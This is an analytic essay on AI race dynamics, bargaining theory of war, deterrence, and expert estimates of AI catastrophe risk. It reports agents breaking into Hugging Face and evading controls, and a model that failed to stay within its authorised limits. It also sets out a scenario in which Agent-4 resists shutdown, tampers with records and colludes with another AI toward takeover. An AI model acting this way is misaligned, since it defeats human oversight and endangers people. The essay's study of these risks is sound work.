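In one hypothetical case, a rational state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its system. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. If a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the risk to humanity of a loss of control would have been only 2% had the United States held back. The American decision makes that outcome five times as likely.

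An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision. The reply is therefore a good argument against stopping alone, but a poor one against stopping together if each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, when companies often use the same models to serve customers and to do AI research.

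### Calls to slow down in 2026

By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter describing the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

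On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

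Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to taking only the first step on its own. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

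Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model by itself over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In an August essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he had called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

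The race model predicts most of this. Evaluators slow a developer only a little, so companies could accept them without waiting for their rivals. Anything that would seriously slow their research had to wait for an agreement. The call also came, unsurprisingly, from a company near the front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head, Amodei, proposed to slow it. In the worked example, the leader gains 0.6 from an agreement on total safety and the follower only 0.3. Amodei may be sincere, but a selfish leader would have made a similar proposal.

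### How much a leader gives up

Developers continued to release more capable models after September. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, although Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay. The three models were very close in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, reported that Fable scored 65 on an index of general ability, Astra 62, and Neon 61.

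Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and pace the frontier.

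In the race model, a leader can be more careful than the follower by exactly the size of its lead. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic could give up that time without necessarily falling behind. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though share prices move for many reasons.

Amodei's speed limit fits the model even better. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to develop its successors. On its own, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, with an exception for safety work. A company would do this if it believed in the longer wait but feared its rivals, or if it mainly wanted to look careful. It will be hard to tell which is true of Anthropic unless Congress passes the longer limit or Anthropic's lead grows.

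### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain. In August it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another agent evaded its controls in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

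In the race model, a company with close rivals would avoid such pauses, but the model assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. A developer whose agents break into another company faces the lawsuits, investigations and lost customers itself. If causing a disaster lowers the winner's payoff by an extra 0.5, the leader's safety in the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to 0.6, but its expected payoff after the penalty would be 0.4, the same as if it stayed behind.

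This is reassuring about accidents that leave courts and customers in place. It offers no protection against the loss of control that Katzke and Futerman describe, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. OpenAI's restraint was also fairly brief, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving the model's predecessor.

In the race model, safety is also purely a disadvantage. Amodei thinks it can be an advantage, because many good researchers prefer a company with responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race to lead on safety also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Both effects could be real. Competition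 for researchers is more likely to spread easy precautions than long delays.

### Enforcing a slower pace

If promises alone aren't stable, an agreement needs inspection. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and has asked other developers to do the same. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI proposed using perplexity to pace development.

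Both measures could reveal how close the competitors are, which may make them more reckless if they have no enforceable agreement. The race model is safest when competitors don't know how close they are, but developers can already see their rivals' products and test scores. They would probably gain more from being able to detect when a rival breaks an agreement.

An American law could provide the enforcement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want a bill, though the White House may be unreceptive. Trump could veto the bill. Some legislators want to go further than Amodei, who considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams'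 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Others fear the regulator, including the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes. He argues that Amodei gives officials a kill switch without explaining how to keep them in check.

A law that bound only American companies would leave China free to catch up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation by the full 90 days, a nine-month lead would be gone after three generations. The actual delay should be shorter, because developers could continue safety work and ordinary research during the wait. But each wait would still shorten the lead unless Chinese developers waited too.

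## Whether rivals would fight over resources

Rival developers and the governments backing them could rush and cut corners without attacking one another. War requires at least one side to prefer fighting to any deal it can get. How likely that is depends on who the rivals are, because companies, states and AI systems have different goals and settle disputes differently.

### Companies, states and AI systems

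AI companies compete mainly for chips, electricity and places to build. A few firms make the most advanced chips, a new data centre can wait years for a connection to the power grid, and many towns don't want one nearby. But a company that needs more electricity can usually pay for it. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner is restarting because of the deal. If either company breaks the agreement, the other can sue.

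Courts and police make it very unlikely that companies would fight each other physically. Even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the result was investigations rather than a counterattack. Commercial rivalry becomes more dangerous when governments join in, for instance by denying chips to a foreign competitor.

States want chips too, but they want security most, and security is harder to share. Only one of two rival countries can be ahead, even if both have more electricity. If one of them breaks a promise, no court can punish it.

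AI systems acting for themselves would want computing power, energy and materials, and would want to avoid being shut down or retrained. They can't currently own property or go to court, so they would have little reason to trust human promises.

### Why most disputes end in a deal

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fight when they could agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses.

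Suppose two sides dispute a resource worth 10, and each would lose 1 by fighting a war. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning everything, so it expects 6 − 1 = 5 from a war. The weaker side expects 4 − 1 = 3. Any agreement that gives the weaker side between 3 and 5, and the stronger side the rest, is better for both than war. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain a war, however badly both sides want the resource.

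Private information can prevent a deal. If the weaker side thinks its chance is 70%, it will demand at least 6, and the stronger side still wants at least 5. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving its real strength can weaken it. For example, a state that described the flaw through which it could enter an enemy's command network would tell the enemy what to repair.

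Another possible obstacle is a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, since rivals can usually trade something else or take turns. Powell (2006) went further and argued that the underlying problem is trust. Two claimants to a throne could avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots, with the odds set by their chances of winning one, but the loser might fight anyway. Two governments drawing lots for the only superintelligence would face the same problem.

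### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Broken promises can cause a war even if both sides agree about everything else. Suppose the resource is worth 1 in each of ten periods, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. A war still reduces each side's payoff by 1. The weaker side has a 40% chance of winning now, so it expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting.

The weaker side's chance of winning will fall to 10% next period and stay there. A war would then be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 to it, so it would not fight even if the stronger side gave it nothing. The most it can get from peace is therefore all of this period's resource, which is worth 1. Attacking now is worth 3, so the weaker side attacks.

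The stronger side would gladly make concessions to prevent this. If it could promise the weaker side 0.4 in every period, the weaker side would get 4 and the stronger side 6, more than the 3 and 5 they expect from war. But from the second period on, the stronger side would gain by breaking its promise, and both sides know it. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

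A slower decline would prevent war. If the weaker side's chance of winning fell evenly from 40% to 10% over the ten periods, the value of going to war would never drop by more than 0.7 from one period to the next, and the stronger side could make up the difference out of the current period's resource. Greater losses from fighting would also prevent war. If each side lost 3 by fighting, the weaker side would expect only 1 from attacking now, which is no more than it could get from peace.

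### How quickly AI could shift the balance

An intelligence explosion might change a country's military prospects faster than ordinary economic growth usually does. A crude way to estimate this is to assume that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined software quality. In the accelerating example from the growth model, a side that stays exactly three months behind would then have a 39% chance of winning at the start, 28% after a year and 10% after 18 months.

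Military strength would not follow software this closely, because weapons take time to build and a nuclear deterrent might still work against a rival with a large software lead. But a government that believed this forecast would expect its chances of winning to shrink, and might attack before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.

AI could also make striking first more valuable. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the ten-period example, suppose one side would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if its rival did. It would expect 5 from attacking first, and its rival would expect 5.5 from doing the same. They can't both get that much from a resource worth 10, so no peace is stable unless someone enforces it.

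Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. Even the leaders of July 1914, who thought this advantage was great, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that the advantage leaves less room for a deal when something else has gone wrong. His argument is somewhat less reassuring for AI, since a new method of cyberattack could appear within weeks, and its owner might expect it to stop working soon.

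### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way for states to prevent such a shift. In their *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* points out that rivals have a motive to intervene even if they expect the state to lose control of its superintelligence, because the loss of control would endanger them too. Rivals could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt a training run, and later openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, with missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centres away from cities and to make the order of these steps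 clear in advance, so that an attack on computers does not grow into a general war. If the threat of sabotage worked, nobody would have to carry it out, the weaker side would keep its 40% chance, and the two sides could return to an ordinary bargain.

RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises three objections to threatening attacks on a rival's AI projects. Neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack.

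The lack of a threshold is especially a problem if an intelligence explosion happens in software alone, because satellites would not reveal it. Spies inside the company might notice, but they would have to judge whether a better model was the start of a runaway lead or a routine improvement.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely, since American security probably isn't good enough to prevent this. But it notes that doubt about whether language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in America. If that doubt persists, China may have excellent information about an American project but be unwilling to risk anything to stop it.

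*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Its proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), aims to make the resulting standoff as stable as possible. The claim about superpowers is plausible, because states have attacked feared weapons programmes on uncertain evidence, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, which Iraq did not. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction of secret cyberattacks than as a reliable way to prevent a superintelligence, because a developer that expected such attacks might hide its work and hurry to finish.

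### Preventive attack and Taiwan

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied whether states might start a preventive war over AGI. They looked at three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

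The ten-period example suggests why. A state with the only AGI might have a 90% chance of winning now but only 50% once its rival catches up. War now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to that state, while peace is worth at most 4.5. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has much worse prospects, because it must act on a forecast and attack an opponent that may already be stronger. MAIM is mostly about this second kind of attacker, so it may address the less likely war.

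Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and might be unable to destroy a rival's programme. It is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

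*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether the danger of conflict comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. If ambiguity is the main danger, getting through that period quickly could be safer, but a slower pace would give governments more time to adjust to each shift in power.

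In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it. In the worked example, it would limit how far the weaker side's chance could fall. If that chance fell only to 34% instead of 10%, the weaker side would no longer have a reason to attack.

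America and China could fight over Taiwan, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A war would probably ruin the factories, which should encourage a deal. But American export controls already deny Chinese developers the best chips. This slows China's progress, and it also means that China would lose less of its AI industry than America would if the factories stopped working.

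Rivals would find it hard to bargain over the factories themselves. Whoever controlled them could build more AI and demand better terms later, so even a fair division might not last. Fearon saw a similar problem with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where the side that holds the high ground is better placed to win the next war. Taiwan's status also involves more than chips, because 23 million people live there.

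### What talks could fix

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026. After their summit, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

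An incident channel could keep a mistake from starting a war. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the US government had attacked. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened, though it would have to share enough technical evidence to convince Beijing.

The channel would not solve the problem in the worked example, where both sides have the same information and still fight. Solving it requires a promise about future power that the other side can check. The governments would have to count large data centres, let inspectors see what the computers were doing, and agree on what would happen if someone cheated. They could negotiate such rules in a regular dialogue, but neither has accepted them.

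### Whether rivalry makes the world safer

Some people think the world is safer because America and China are close competitors in AI. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) puts the gap between them at about seven months and calls this essentially parity. It argues that AI probably can't be governed without parity, because both superpowers have to accept the rules. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have been used in war only when a single country had them.

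A monopoly would remove one reason for restraint, and Burdette and Demelash's conclusion supports that part of the argument. But seven months is a small gap only if progress is slow. If software quality doubled every month, the follower would be behind by a factor of 128.

The article mentions the Cuban missile crisis as a time when the threat of mutual destruction prevented the use of nuclear weapons, but in 1962 America had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union didn't need to match America to deter an attack. It only needed enough weapons that some might get through. With AI, it isn't obvious how much capability a weaker country would need to deter a stronger one.

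In the bargaining model, unequal rivals can live in peace if the division of resources reflects their strength. Stability matters more than equality. Two evenly matched countries whose positions could change within months might be in more danger than two countries with a stable gap between them. Close competition also gives developers more reason to cut back on safety. Parity could still help negotiations, since a government that doesn't expect to win has more reason to accept limits.

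### Language models in crisis games

Leaders might ask AI for advice during a crisis, or let it act when there is little time to decide. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to ensure retaliation after an attack, as a precedent for automating a launch. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises.

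In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups often made similar choices, but the models' answers changed surprisingly little when the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

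Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for a battlefield, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, and threats led to further escalation more often than to concessions.

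The 95% figure comes from only 21 games, played by models that are now several releases old, and should not be read as a forecast. The researcher invented the crises and chose which moves were available. The models had nothing to lose and, as in the blackmail tests, may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Human players sometimes use nuclear weapons in games too. The experiments do show that a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still use one when it is playing a president, so an army that wanted to use AI in a crisis would have to test it for that job.

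### War between AI and people

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and misaligned AI systems. He considers only systems with roughly human-level power, because a much stronger AI would have no need to bargain with people. The AI systems would not need a government of their own to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars, which loosely organised groups can fight.

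Goldstein thinks both sides would find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. Multiple-choice test scores don't show how an AI would perform in a war, and there would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Some weapons would affect only one side, such as a biological weapon that kills people but doesn't damage software. People might also assume that AI will always be docile, put their own chance of victory at 100%, and so see no reason to offer anything.

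Trust would be even harder because people would expect AI to keep getting stronger, which would make them the declining side. The most obvious subjects for negotiation would also change the balance of power. For example, accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and letting it improve itself would weaken people.

Goldstein also worries that once a war started, neither side would know how to limit it. Human enemies sometimes spare cities or stop at a river because each expects the other to do the same, but an AI may have no cities or borders. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so, and that confidence is hard to have in an enemy with nothing comparable to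 lose.

His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. He also suggests giving them territory. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for basic private-law rights, which would let AI systems trade with people and expect courts to enforce the deals. They accept that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict, and think the law might also need to impose duties on AI.

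Rights would give an AI something to lose, and they are a sensible response to the problem that nobody can make an AI a binding promise. But property rights that kept the peace at first could also let an AI buy computers until it was too strong to need peace. Goldstein's cap on growth would have to come before those rights or at the same time. A bargain may also be useful to both sides only briefly. If AI goes from human-level to far beyond it within a year, people would have to design these institutions before they knew what kind of AI they would be bargaining with.

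Goldstein's argument doesn't require all AI systems to be on one side. Systems from different developers could have different goals, and some might help people against the others.

### Promises that machines could check

AI systems might be better than governments at making credible promises, because people can't prove what they will do next year, while a program can sometimes read another program's code to check how it will act. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* starts from "program equilibrium", a part of game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before acting.

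A simple program might cooperate if the other program is identical to it and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. A player who wanted to cheat would have to submit a different program, and the other program would detect the difference and refuse. In the ten-period example, the stronger side could hand the resource to an AI that was certain to give the weaker side 0.4 in every period. The weaker side's AI could inspect that AI, and neither side would have a reason to fight.

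Commitments could also cause wars. If two AI systems each bind themselves, before they meet, to accept no less than 60% of a disputed resource, neither can give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents in its model need not reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan. Rendall and colleagues expect that binding commitments could help states threaten each other as well as cooperate.

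Current systems can't make such promises reliably. Nobody can verify a promise by reading a model's weights, and a more capable AI might understand them only partly. Even an AI that understood them fully would need to know that the program it examined was the one in charge. A government could show its rival a trustworthy AI and keep another in a hidden data centre. Any agreement between AIs would therefore also need checks on the chips they run on.

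### A scenario in which the AIs divide the universe

Steven Veld explores a bargain of this kind in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). He makes two main changes to the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

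In September 2027, Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At DeepCent, China's leading developer, it secretly joins forces with Deep-1, another misaligned system. Each would betray the other if it could take power alone, but neither can. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 becomes the much more capable Deep-2.

NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, keeping Elaris's model, Elara-3, which is mostly aligned. The American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The President still decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has hidden copies of itself abroad. It publishes its weights and offers to help any government that fears American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and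 Brazil, cautiously accept.

By December, three AI systems have something to bargain with.

| AI system | What it holds | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Elara-3, working for the United States and its allies | Far more computing power than its rivals, and a narrow lead in AI | Earth and 25% of space |
| Deep-2 | Control over much of China's military technology | 50% of space |
| Agent-4 | Access to weapons in many countries, and viruses that terrorist groups are starting to make | 25% of space |

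An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but follows Elara-3's advice to go no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war that would weaken human defences. They now contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe.

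These two are in the same position as the weaker side in the worked example. They put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and they know it will shrink as Elara-3 improves. They hold back because the three systems can design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal after the balance of power changes. It will run on most of the world's AI chips and also police a public arms control treaty.

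The deal gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 75% of space, although they have only a 10% chance of winning a war. Suppose people value the whole universe at 100, and Earth with a quarter of space at 95, because a quarter is already more than they can imagine using. A war they would win 90% of the time is worth at most 90 to them, even before they count the dead, so they should accept the deal. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 value every galaxy equally and would have gained from any share above 10%. Elara-3 gave them far more than they needed to keep the peace, so their large share resulted more from hard bargaining than from strength.

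Under the treaty, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips, and search for secret laboratories. Factories need most of 2028 to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. After that, people get fusion power, a basic income and eventually other planets. Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, whose AI advisers have betrayed them. Countries join an American-led world government. An agreement known only to the highest levels of the American government permanently closes three-quarters of space to humanity.

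Veld says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into various problems, and he isn't sure whether the problems reflect something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

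In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both designers of Consensus-1 are misaligned, so neither bargains for people. In Veld's version, people survive because one of the three negotiators is on their side and has the most computing power. Veld admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. The treaty also depends on equipment for monitoring data centres, which is ready in time only because people had invested in it before the crisis.

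## How likely each future is

A story as detailed as Veld's will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. Each of the four futures is more likely than any single story about it, because it could come about in many ways, but nobody can measure how much more likely. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn every year, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about a survey of AI researchers, warns that such probability estimates are expert guesses about a risk without precedent.

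Researchers can break a future into steps and estimate the probability of each, or they can ask people for an overall probability. Both methods depend on judgement, and most of the resulting estimates concern only one of the four futures.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation, in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimates how likely misaligned AI is to permanently take power from practically all of humanity by 2070. Carlsmith divided the question into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

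| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
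| The problem grows until practically everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities can double the result. If the first five were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, for example, the result would be about 10%. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, also gets about 10%.

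Carlsmith considered his estimate rough. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make a danger look too small. People hesitate to call anything 95% likely, so each extra step tends to pull the total too far down. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the total is 74%, but someone too cautious to go above 80% would get 26%. It is also hard to imagine how learning that the earlier steps had happened would change one's estimate of the next. A person who had watched AI do a trillion dollars of damage, despite years of warnings, might lose confidence that people could contain the next failure. A catastrophe could also skip a step, for instance if somebody with no strong incentive built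 a dangerous system out of curiosity.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that Carlsmith's framing should be about reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than about avoiding a catastrophe. The choice of framing can change the estimate a great deal. If reaching such a state requires four achievements, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all four is only 41%, so listing the things that must go right makes safety look unlikely.

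A chain of steps can also make a danger look too large. If it leaves out a necessary step that has a 50% chance, the true figure is half the calculated one. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that asking for a single overall number can also hide how many things have to happen. He tried a version with only three steps and again got about 5%, though this was a weak check because he was so used to thinking in six. He also suspects that detailed pictures of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed.

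Carlsmith's calculation covers the future of indifferent goals and somewhat more, because it doesn't require a single system to get far ahead. He excluded cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% estimate doesn't include the chance that a founder or president takes over with an obedient system.

### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. It ran the third round in October 2023 and kept almost all the earlier questions (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results from 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species",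 and their median answer was 5%.

Other respondents answered a narrower question about people being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the disaster. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, according to DailyAI.

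AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after excluding replies from people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Across the three versions of the question combined, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

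Nine out of ten people invited did not reply, and nobody knows how their answers would have differed. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, since their companies publish less than they used to. The answers also date from well before the Hugging Face attack.

Wording also seems to have affected the answers in the fourth round. Respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 as the date when people could automate every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. If a change of wording can move a date by 56 years, the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% risk may not mean much.

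Tim van Erven, who took part in the 2023 round, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. A survey can establish that without explaining the danger. But the lack of a mechanism is a serious problem for comparing the four futures, because a respondent who answered 10% might have been thinking of misaligned AI, a nuclear war, or both. It also isn't clear whether a dictator who kept everyone alive would count as disempowering the species.

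### Dividing a catastrophe among scenarios

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios for how it happened, plus "other".

Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In another, many systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence eventually push people aside. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people gradually lose influence. In the fourth scenario, AI makes a war between people possible. In the fifth, people deliberately misuse AI.

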